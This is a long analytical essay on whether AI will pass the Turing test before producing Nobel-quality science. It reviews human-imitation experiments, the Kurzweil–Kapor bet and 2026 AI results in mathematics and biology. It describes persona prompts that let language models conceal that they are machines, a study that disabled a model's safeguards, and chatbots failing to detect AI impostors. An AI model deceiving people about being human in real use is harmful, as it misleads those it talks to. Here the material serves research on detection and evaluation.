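In Jones and Bergen's third experiment, each game lasted fifteen minutes, and interrogators couldn't end it early. That was still well short of the hour that the AGI-09 surveyors had suggested. The experiment involved 205 Prolific workers and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they tested GPT-5 instead.

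*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56% and Eliza won 17%. Both language models had the persona prompt, and both passed.

With ten extra minutes, LLaMa's win rate fell by nine points among comparable interrogators, from 65% in the five-minute games with Prolific workers to 56%, and Eliza's fell by ten. LLaMa's overall win rate in the five-minute games was also 56%, but that figure includes games with undergraduates. If the three machines played about equal numbers of games, LLaMa's drop could easily be chance. The results are better evidence that extra time gave interrogators no dramatic advantage than that it gave them none. GPT-5's lower score compared with GPT-4.5 may reflect the longer conversation or the different model, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

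Temtsin and colleagues (2025) got a very different result from a three-party game with GPT-4 Turbo in which interrogators could question the witnesses for as long as they liked. Only one participant failed to identify the machine. The researchers designed the game to follow Turing's instructions closely and, as a benchmark, also ran a version in which a man imitated a woman.

A small sample can make a win rate imprecise, but luck is an unlikely explanation for that result. Even with only ten interrogators, all guessing at random, the chance of one mistake or none would have been about 1%.

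The choice of model probably explains this result better than the lack of a time limit. GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B. GPT-4o, a slightly later model, won only 21% of its games without a persona in Jones and Bergen's test, and those games lasted at most five minutes. Jones and Bergen also note that in previous three-party tests of older language models, interrogators caught the machine more than 90% of the time. The prompt may matter just as much, since GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when only the prompt changed. So a GPT-4 model without a carefully chosen persona would probably lose badly whatever the time limit, and we can't infer from the unlimited game how well a newer model would do in a long interrogation.

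*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, reports another live test that supports this reading. In a mobile app, a judge questioned one person and GPT-3.5 Turbo for 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges. The judges identified the machine every time. The model sometimes said it was an AI when asked a personal or unsafe question, and it discussed technical topics in chemistry and physics too easily. The length and timing of its messages also differed from those of people typing on phones, despite attempts to disguise this.

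In a variation, the people tried to write like the machine, and the judges were still right every time. This supports Turing's remark that a man pretending to be a machine would do poorly, though Turing expected slow and inaccurate arithmetic to give the man away.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-3-70B and disabled its safeguards. In 188 trials with 28 people, the judges were no longer perfect in conversations of up to eight exchanges, though they improved as the conversations got longer. Because the researchers made both changes at once, we can't tell how much each contributed. The improvement is some evidence that time helps judges, at least against a model of that generation.

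A proper test of duration would compare five-minute conversations with hour-long ones, using the same model, prompt and participants. Until someone runs that test, the safest conclusion is that the model and its instructions explain most of the difference between these studies, and that longer conversations make passing somewhat harder.

### Word association and other narrow tasks

Most interrogators in these games never asked for anything like French's ratings of invented words. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) describes the closest large experiment. The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, then ran 72,191 tests in which human or AI judges decided whether an answer came from a person. The figures below come from the September 2025 manuscript.

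The language tasks were word association, describing a picture and conversation. In the word association task, people and models replied to a cue word with the first word it suggested. Judges then saw one reply at a time and had to say whether a person or a model had written it. They correctly identified 58% of the human replies and 47% of the model replies.

Zhang and colleagues combined the two rates into a score that they called imitation detectability:

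D = ½ × (share of human answers judged human + share of machine answers judged machine)

A score of 1 means the judges were always right, and guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored 0.53 on word association and 0.57 on both picture descriptions and conversations. Calling every answer human would also score 0.5, but the judges in this study called human answers human somewhat more often than they called machine answers human.

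French's interrogator would apparently have had trouble judging from a single association, but would ask up to a hundred questions and compare the answers with a poll. Zhang and colleagues did something a little like this when they trained a simple classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, on labelled human and machine associations. It did far better than the human judges, so the machine's replies contained statistical traces that people couldn't see when judging one word at a time.

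The classifiers' results fit French's argument better than the human judges' results do, but they don't test his prediction. The language models in the word association task were old, including GPT-3 and Word2Vec, a 2013 system that represents each word as a list of numbers. Some of the classifiers also used number lists from the same system that had generated the replies, which made those replies very easy to detect. Zhang and colleagues combined three classifiers to limit this problem, but did not remove it entirely. Ordinary word associations also need not involve a body. A current model might leave fewer traces, or different ones.

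The conversation task gave similar results. Judges read finished conversations of up to 24 messages and recognised 66% of the human contributions and 47% of the machine ones. They did slightly better with longer conversations, and found the machines easier to spot when the topic was technology (D = 0.60) than when it was music (D = 0.53).

Reading a finished conversation is a weaker test than taking part in one, because the judge can't ask questions. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) found that people who read Turing test transcripts were less accurate than the interrogators who had held the conversations. The same probably applies to Zhang and colleagues' conversations, although their live test also used a different model and different topics.

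The other three tasks were naming the main colour of a picture, listing the objects in it, and predicting where people would look. They have little to do with a typed Turing test, but the last one illustrates a risk in all such tests. Judges who saw eye movements that belonged to a different picture were right only half the time, so a machine could fool them partly because they did not know what human eye movements should look like.

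The most useful result for predicting which milestone will come first is from picture description, a task with established measures of accuracy. A system named GIT scored higher on accuracy than one named BLIP, but BLIP's descriptions were harder to tell from a person's. Across the models, how well a model imitated people had almost no correlation with its scores on standard performance measures. Describing pictures is far from doing great science, but these results show that a model can be better at a task without being better at passing for human.

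### Imitating one particular person

A witness in an ordinary Turing test can resemble any person. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, November 2026) describes a harder version, the Personal Imitation Game, in which the interrogator talks to a "target" and an impersonator who is trying to pass as that target. All three know one another.

They first ran the game with ten groups of three human participants. The interrogator picked the real target in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which is not significantly better than guessing. The players discussed an imaginary problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules disallowed unrelated personal questions, such as one about a birthday present, which could have let a friend identify the target.

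The researchers then built a system to imitate their lead author. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, his personality test results, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the system also searched an archive of 434,085 messages from his conversations between 2013 and 2024 and added the 50 most relevant passages to the prompt. They did not train the model on any of this material.

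Twenty of the author's friends took part without knowing that one player would be a machine. When the system played against a friend who was also imitating the author, interrogators picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it played against the author, they picked him in 13 of 20. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, and with so few rounds, the true rate at which interrogators picked the author correctly could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. The experiment therefore does not establish that the system imitated him better than his friends did, or that interrogators could tell it apart from him.

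His friends' observations are more informative than the score. The system copied his habits but used them too often or at the wrong moment. One friend complained of too many emojis, and another noticed the same greeting three times in the same format. A third said the author usually saved a favourite exclamation for the end of a conversation, while the system used it early. Others noticed that the system didn't argue back as he tends to. When one interrogator called him incompetent, the system ignored the insult.

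It is easy to extract a person's habits from old messages, but it seems harder to use them with the right frequency, which includes knowing when to leave them out. Better instructions might fix some of this, since the prompt told the system to stay on topic, which may have discouraged disagreement. But the prompt also told the system not to repeat messages, and it repeated them anyway.

The result also depends on how well the interrogator knows the person being imitated. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a separate project, the Individual Turing Test, in which current methods failed to fool a person's acquaintances but did much better with strangers. A stranger can only judge whether the behaviour seems human, and far more behaviour fits that description than fits one particular person.

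Only 6 of the 20 friends said afterwards that they had suspected an AI, partly because they assumed the impostor they were trying to catch was human. This suggests that a machine may pass more easily when nobody has raised the possibility of one, as in most online conversations.

### Can better judges catch the machine?

If ordinary people ask the wrong questions, experts might be better judges. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts for their language tasks. The experts recognised more of the machine-made answers than other judges did, but were no better at recognising the human answers. They only read finished answers and could not ask their own questions to expose a weakness, which is where expertise should help most.

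Zhang and colleagues gave ordinary judges a short period of practice, telling them after each answer whether they had been right. The judges improved only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

*When machines judge humanness* tested whether seven chatbots, including ChatGPT 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could tell if a hidden participant was an AI by asking up to ten questions. Across 238 tests, they identified an AI participant as an AI only three times. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, October 2026) reported that chatbots had caught three AI participants in 98 tests, apparently in the same study. If so, the chatbots caught about 3% of the AI participants.

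The chatbots were too ready to call participants human. On average they gave human participants a 78% chance of being human and AI participants an 88% chance. The higher figure for AI participants shows that they were also looking for the wrong signs. They asked most often about emotions, memory and behaviour, and usually justified their verdicts by saying that a personality or an emotion seemed authentic. Jones and Bergen's human interrogators had made much the same mistake.

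Zhang and colleagues' classifiers did better because they had learned from labelled examples of both kinds of answer. ChatGPT also judged conversations poorly without an example, and improved after seeing a single labelled one. A machine can therefore be a good detector if it has been trained for the task, but a chatbot isn't one by default.

None of these studies put AI specialists in a live three-party test against a recent model, and Dolan suggests expert judges for future research. Some of the AGI-09 experts had in mind an expert interrogator with plenty of time, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a controlled test in which experts questioned a leading language model for an hour or more. The longest fixed-length test in Jones and Bergen's series lasted fifteen minutes.

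### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. They agreed on detailed rules for a much stricter test because both knew that a short conversation would not settle the question.

Their test has three judges, three human "foils" and one machine. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in total. The machine has to meet two conditions:

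- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the machine's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

The second condition compares the machine with people, so a machine that every judge accepted as human would still fail if all those people seemed more human.

In a two-hour test at the pace of Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, each witness would send a judge about 88 replies, compared with about four in a typical five-minute game. If a machine had a 5% chance of giving itself away in each reply, it would get through four replies undetected 81% of the time but through 88 only about 1% of the time, so a machine that wins most short games may still lose a long one.

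Another weakness of the bet is that it uses only three judges. At least two of the four candidates always meet the ranking condition, and ties can let more through. A machine indistinguishable from the foils would therefore meet it at least half the time, but far from always. A fair verdict would need both the bet's long interviews and a number of games closer to that in Jones and Bergen's study.

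### What this means for the arguments about difficulty

The experiments support the claim that concealment is a separate requirement. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability with and without the persona prompt, but its win rate was 73% with the prompt and 36% without it. A machine could clearly be good enough for some demanding intellectual task and still fail the Turing test because it behaved like a machine. But the AGI-09 expert's argument that this would make the test harder than Nobel-quality science depends on concealment taking a lot of work, and in short conversations it took only written instructions.

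The expert who expected human idiosyncrasies to be the obstacle has a somewhat better case. Language models can talk convincingly for fifteen minutes about boredom, love or a bad day at work, which are the things interrogators ask about. But they fail when the judge knows the person well or when a program can analyse many answers together. If French's version of the argument is right, any machine that hasn't lived as a human will keep failing in these ways. The short tests don't support that prediction, but nobody has yet tested it properly on a current model, so it could still be right.

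Interrogators judged mainly by style, and only one game in eight included a test of knowledge or reasoning. GPT-4.5 could therefore win most of its games without showing much of the intelligence the test was supposed to reveal, which gives some support to those who thought conversation could be mastered by shortcuts. But the old tricks alone are not enough, since interrogators rejected Eliza in more than three-quarters of games. To pass, a program had to reply sensibly to whatever interrogators typed, even if they rarely typed anything difficult.

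Experts who expected machines to pass the Turing test before producing Nobel-quality science were right if they meant a short conversation with an ordinary person. The evidence is much weaker for a two-hour interview, and an expert who meant that could reasonably say that no machine has yet passed.

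## How far AI has come towards Nobel-quality science

Science has no score equivalent to the win rate in a Turing test, so anyone judging whether a machine has done Nobel-quality work must first decide what would count.

### Judging a machine's discovery

King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* calls for benchmarks that measure novelty, correctness, autonomy and scientific significance. A result can do well on one and fail on another. For example, if a computer multiplies two random thousand-digit numbers, the answer is almost certainly new and correct, but it has no scientific significance.

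It is hard to establish that a model's claim is novel. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a claim may be new to the model but old in the literature. It may also be missing from the literature because it is wrong. A model can also describe a known mechanism in new words without adding anything.

Establishing that a machine's result is correct requires a check that doesn't depend on the machine. Otherwise one system can propose a hypothesis, choose the experiment, interpret the data and approve its own conclusion, and an early mistake may survive every step. King wants different laboratories to reproduce a result, because repeating a measurement on the same equipment reduces random error but leaves any bias in place, such as a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The right check also depends on the claim, since a proof checker can verify a theorem but can't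 answer a question about yeast.

Autonomy needs evidence of its own. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) separates it from scientific quality, for which it requires novelty, validity, impact, reliability and provenance, meaning a record of how the result came about. Without that record, outsiders can't tell how much a person contributed. King proposes six levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the machine does | What people do |
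|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the calculations or searches they request | Everything else |
| 1 | One limited task, such as analysing a data set | Define the task, supply the data, interpret the result |
| 2 | Several linked tasks, perhaps proposing hypotheses | Control the research and intervene repeatedly |
| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments within a fixed question | Set the goal, the available actions and the limits |
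| 4 | Poses smaller questions and runs a research programme | Set broad goals, resources and ethical limits |
| 5 | Finds important problems and invents new concepts and methods | Nothing in the discovery itself |

A more autonomous system does not necessarily do better science. King notes that a Level 3 system might make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produced only trivial or incorrect work. The question on the AGI-09 form was about a machine doing Nobel-quality work, which rules out Level 0 and probably Level 1. It is less clear whether Level 2 qualifies, and the most famous result of 2026 is at that level.

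### Why prizes are a poor clock

Nobel committees wait until a discovery's value is clear, which can take a few years or several decades. Shinya Yamanaka received his prize six years after his work on stem cells. Peyton Rous found a virus that causes tumours in chickens in 1911 and won in 1966. If a machine made a discovery tomorrow, the prize could come in the 2030s or the 2080s, and it would go to people rather than the machine. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, the field where machines have done best.

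A prize can also come before the milestone is reached. Half of the 2024 chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. David Baker won the other half for designing proteins by computer. The award for AlphaFold was deserved and came quickly, as AlphaFold 2 appeared in a journal only in 2021. The AlphaFold database now offers predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

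But the committee honoured two people for building a tool, AlphaFold. People chose the problem, the training data and the measure of success, and AlphaFold then predicted protein structures. It did not design experiments or revise a theory when a prediction failed. King classes it as predictive AI and remarks that "a useful predictor is not automatically a scientist". The physicist Ernst Ruska likewise shared the 1986 physics prize largely for the electron microscope, which he had helped to invent in the 1930s, and people did not take his prize as evidence that the microscope itself had done Nobel-quality science.

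### Two counterexamples

The strongest AI-produced results of 2026 are in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and two of the best known disprove a famous conjecture.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A large square grid with unit spacing gives almost 2*n* pairs, since most points have four neighbours and each pair uses two points. A grid with a spacing of one fifth of a unit gives almost 6*n* pairs, since most points have twelve others at distance 1. Four of these are five steps away along a row or column, and eight are three steps one way and four the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Still finer grids raise the multiple of *n* without limit, but very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the number of pairs would grow more slowly than *n*¹⁺ᵟ for every fixed δ above zero.

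An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. It needed only one value of δ for which ever larger arrangements of points matched or exceeded *n*¹⁺ᵟ. The model produced the argument. People had posed the problem, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never flattens anything, and the conjecture held that another polynomial map can always undo it. A single map that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute the conjecture. Nobody can undo such a map, because the result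 doesn't show which of the two points it came from.

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on X. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that he found it with Anthropic's model Fable 5. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem, and the model worked on it during the football World Cup final. Several independent mathematicians have verified the counterexample.

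Anyone can verify the map by calculating the determinant and substituting the points, but finding it was harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao judged it highly unlikely that brute force would have found it. This matters because a machine might otherwise find a counterexample by blind search. The conjecture is now known to be false in three or more dimensions and is still open in two.

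### Faster algorithms that are hardly faster

The October 2026 results on algorithms are less famous outside computer science but may have changed more of their field. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the standard method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of places in a network of *n* places, and the standard method takes about *n*³ steps. Many researchers assumed that nobody could lower either exponent.

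*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, disproved the assumptions that 3SUM requires essentially quadratic time and APSP essentially cubic time. It lowers the exponents from 2 and 3 to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

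These algorithms will not make satnavs faster. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, and the extra work in a complicated method could easily outweigh that saving. The result matters because computer scientists had used the two assumptions to argue that dozens of other problems could not be solved much faster either. Those problems may still be hard, but the arguments no longer support that conclusion.

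### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the zeta function equals zero has a real part of exactly ½. Because the zeta function encodes the prime numbers, the conjecture would limit how irregular the primes can be. For example, a standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. If Riemann was right, the estimate cannot be off by more than about 550 at that point, and this limit grows only a little faster than the square root of the number one counts up to.

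An unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude made a first attempt at the hypothesis in the summer of 2026. It failed, but proved a new result about a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the result AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes, and added that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than a week before. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product of the original request. Claude volunteered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then worked out how it related to earlier research.

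On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. There is no ordinary paper because, according to Alpöge, the proof took up more than 250,000 pages (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*).

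The proof is correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after four checks:

- **The statement.** A valid proof of the wrong statement would be worthless, so the volunteers used the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted.
- **The code.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same result.
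- **The match.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- **The logic.** Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of them come with a proof of their own that they cannot accept a false one.

The last check of the claimed Riemann Hypothesis proof ran on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered. By coincidence, a human-written 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared on or around the day of the certification. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models found problems in the draft within hours.

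Alpöge's share of the work was larger than in the Jacobian case. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account. He started the search in a simpler mathematical setting, then moved it to one where two ideas might be combined. The work took months, and Claude made a crucial suggestion towards the end. That puts the proof at Level 2 on King's scale, since an expert chose the direction and kept intervening. The evidence for this division of labour is mostly Alpöge's word, and he works for the company that makes Claude, so a published log of the conversations would be useful.

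De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof nobody understands isn't even a proof in the sense that matters, let alone a great discovery, because a proof should be something people can share, follow and learn from. They admit that mathematicians' written proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. The Lean code has no gaps but is hard to follow, and experts told Quanta that they could make no sense of Alpöge's four-page outline.

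This objection is a good reason to want more than the code, but not a reason to think the result is unimportant. Number theorists have published many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems no longer need the assumption. The new ideas are somewhere in the 17 million lines, and Torres reports that Scott Aaronson expects extracting them to take years. Physicists could read the papers on quantum mechanics, but they also had to wait to learn what the theory meant.

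### Results from a single prompt

If the Riemann proof had been the only success, an expert like Alpöge might deserve most of the credit. But OpenAI released 377 results in October 2026, and Torres notes that most of them came from a single prompt, after which people had no part in finding the answer. None is as important as the Riemann hypothesis, but together they make it hard to argue that a gifted human guide always deserves most of the credit.

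The previous month, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid motion. Like the Riemann hypothesis, it is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. This result would be the best example of a machine doing great mathematics, but it started a bitter argument over how much the model's solution depended on the work of human mathematicians already studying the problem. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University later announced a stronger solution, on the same day as the Riemann proof. Given the dispute over OpenAI's result, the unit distance result is safer evidence of what a model can do by itself.

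All these successes answered questions that people had already chosen. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged this limitation after one of the company's releases. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes him saying that "we still haven't solved math" and that OpenAI's Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics.

### Biology

Laboratory science has nothing comparable yet. The most ambitious claim came on 23 September 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had set up a molecular biology laboratory and that its AI system, Claude, had made a first discovery there. Claude agents read the literature and form hypotheses, and human scientists test what the agents report. For this discovery, about 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found what Anthropic described as a system reminiscent of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

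MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports that the agents found a pattern of repeats around an enzyme biologists already knew. Anthropic said nobody had described this pattern before. As of early October, nobody knew what the system did.

The announcement annoyed some biologists. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. The history of CRISPR supports them. Japanese researchers noticed its odd repeats in 1987. Biologists showed in 2007 that the repeats help bacteria fight viruses, the editing tool followed in 2012, and two of its inventors won the Nobel Prize in 2020. Claude's agents have reached something like the 1987 stage. Sifting millions of sequences for a promising one is still useful, and it would be tedious to do by hand.

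There is also a dispute about who found the pattern first. In October, CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had shared that work with Claude. Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that the search had involved more human guidance than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told the New York Times that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them.

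If Mestre is right about the guidance, the agents were less autonomous than they seemed. Even if they found the pattern unaided, which would show real ability, the Copenhagen team found it first. In either case, the result is not close to a Nobel-quality discovery, because that depends on what the enzyme system turns out to do.

OpenAI's result of 24 November is more modest and better tested. Its paper, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, showed that general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job that usually takes specialised biology software. Proteins based on the designs showed signs of binding to all five chosen targets. Specialised models still helped supply sequences and select candidates.

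About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News, summarising a report by Nature's journalists. That rate is useful because a laboratory that made 26 designs would have a 95% chance of getting at least one that bound, if each had the same independent chance. But binding is only the first thing a protein drug has to do, and Baker's group was already designing proteins by computer when he won his half of the 2024 prize. The new work differs mainly in the kind of model used, and people chose the targets and ran the experiments.

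### Can the models tell what matters?

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the group reported that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

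On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the main findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so someone else needs to judge their results.

Epoch AI studies trends in AI, so its tasks are very different from work in chemistry or medicine, and its staff graded the models against their own working habits. The trial is still good evidence that models that can solve famous problems can be mediocre at ordinary research.

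A second test measured only judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) had models pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

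With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so even the best model may have done little better than chance, and we shouldn't read much into Astra's score falling below 50%. The rerun does suggest that this kind of judgement had not improved along with mathematical ability, which had risen sharply between August and November. We should also be cautious about the human score of 77%, because it suggests that experts disagree a good deal about which research is promising and that some of the "wrong" answers may have been defensible.

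Both tests are consistent with the view of King that people are still better at identifying important questions, as opposed to merely tractable ones.

### Discoverer or instrument?

The companies give credit in different ways. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that OpenAI has signed the mathematical results it has posted since the unit distance disproof as "OpenAI", without naming any human authors. A spokesperson said one such paper was the work of everyone at the company. Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Google DeepMind still publishes under its researchers' names, and dozens of them signed a paper in *Science* in October. These bylines reflect company policy and don't establish who had the ideas.

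Thousands of mathematicians have signed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* since June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. The declaration says that credit and responsibility belong only to people, and that AI can obscure the collective human labour behind a result. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026) argues that, in science generally, an AI agent can't be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible. Pennock would not call it a scientist either, and he says the people who use it must supervise it, disclose what it did and answer for the result.

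AFP's *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (2026) reports that two winners of the 2026 Nobel Prize in medicine said in December that they expect AI to unlock discoveries, provided that researchers use it as a tool and do not rely on it entirely. Their condition is advice about how to do science well, and it would be sound even if AI had some of the best ideas.

The Fields medallist Tim Gowers sees the unit distance disproof differently. He points out that the model drew on difficult mathematics that people had produced, but he doesn't think any human should get credit for the solution. This seems right, because every mathematician uses other people's theorems, and we don't normally credit a new proof to whoever proved the old ones.

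David Holmes, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, told Quanta that an author has traditionally been the person who had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for it, could answer questions about it and built a reputation on it. An AI system can't do all of these, but only who had the idea matters for deciding whether a machine has produced Nobel-quality science. The need for someone to take responsibility is still a good reason for journals to insist on a human name. The new preprint server Hexagon does so, and also asks how much of the paper that person understands.

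Whether an AI system counts as an instrument or a collaborator depends partly on what it supplied. AlphaFold is much like a telescope, which supplies an image while an astronomer decides where to point it and what the image means. The OpenAI model supplied the whole argument in the unit distance disproof, so a definition of "instrument" broad enough to include it would also include a hired mathematician. The Riemann proof looks like a collaboration. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which implies that the two had kept a similar pace until then.

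### A verdict for each field

If Nobel-quality work means solving a problem of the highest importance, AI produced such work in mathematics and theoretical computer science in 2026. The Riemann proof meets any standard of importance and correctness, though a person shared in the work. The unit distance disproof is less important, but the model did the reasoning itself. The 3SUM result overturned assumptions that a whole field had relied on. An objector would have to insist on a single result as important as the Riemann proof and as independent as the unit distance disproof. The Navier–Stokes solution may already be one, depending on how the dispute about its origins is resolved.

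In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates predicts that we will remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. He may well be right about solving problems that someone has already stated. But no model has yet posed a question that reorganised a branch of mathematics, and the results on research judgement give little reason to expect one to do so immediately. Anyone who thinks great science begins with the question can therefore fairly say that AI has not yet reached that milestone.

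AI has not produced Nobel-quality work in laboratory science. The best candidates are an enzyme system with no known function and some proteins that bind to their targets. Part of the gap is that a discovery's significance takes time to become clear, and the September discovery of the enzyme system could look much more significant in five years. It would become a serious candidate if the system turned out to do something important, an outside laboratory confirmed this, and Anthropic's records showed that the agents had picked it out without being steered towards it. Until then, AI's part in laboratory science is mostly at Levels 1 and 2. King's robot Adam was already more autonomous than that in 2009, but it discovered only minor facts about yeast.

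## What each ordering implies about intelligence

Experts who predict whether machines will pass the Turing test before or after they can do Nobel-quality science are also making a claim about intelligence. They assume something about which abilities each milestone requires and whether those abilities have to develop together.

### The last ability to arrive

A machine reaches a milestone when it gains the last ability the milestone requires. Suppose, for illustration, that machines learn to converse in year 5, to disguise themselves as human (by concealment and by imitating human quirks) in year 6, and to make great discoveries in year 9. Nobel-quality science requires discovery but not disguise, so machines reach that milestone in year 9. The date for the Turing test depends on whether the test also requires discovery, which experts dispute. The table shows both possibilities, then repeats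 them with disguise delayed until year 11.

| What the Turing test requires | Disguise arrives | Turing test | Nobel-quality science |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conversation and disguise | Year 6 | Year 6 | Year 9 |
| Conversation, disguise and discovery | Year 6 | Year 9 | Year 9 |
| Conversation and disguise | Year 11 | Year 11 | Year 9 |
| Conversation, disguise and discovery | Year 11 | Year 11 | Year 9 |

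If the containment claim is true, the test requires discovery, so machines can't pass it before year 9. But the claim alone would only make the test tie with discovery. The test comes later than discovery only if disguise does too, and in that case it comes later whether or not it requires discovery. An expert who is sure that disguise will arrive last therefore doesn't need the containment claim.

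The expert who said that a machine "additionally needs to fake" human traits seems to have added the time needed to develop faking to the time needed to develop a machine capable of discovery. That is right if developers start on faking only once they have such a machine. If they work on both at once, faking may be ready first and cause no delay.

The survey's medians suggest that not all 21 experts accepted the containment claim. Anyone who accepts it should date the Turing test no earlier than Nobel-quality science. If all the experts had done so, the median date for the test could not have been earlier than the median for the science. But the medians were 2040 for the test and 2045 for the science, so at least one expert rejected the claim or gave inconsistent dates, assuming the same people answered both questions.

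### What a five-minute pass refutes

The containment claim says that every machine able to pass the test can also do Nobel-quality science, so a single machine that can do only the first refutes it. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B both passed the five-minute test run by Jones and Bergen, and nobody has credited either with a discovery of that importance. The experiment did not measure scientific ability, so the argument that these models can't do such science rests on the absence of a discovery. That absence is fairly good evidence in LLaMa's case, because Meta released the model for anyone to download in 2024 and researchers have had more than two years to try it.

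A persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, so a defender of the claim might reply that the older models had the ability and nobody found the right instructions. But the major mathematical results of 2026 came from newer models, which suggests that the older ones lacked more than a good prompt.

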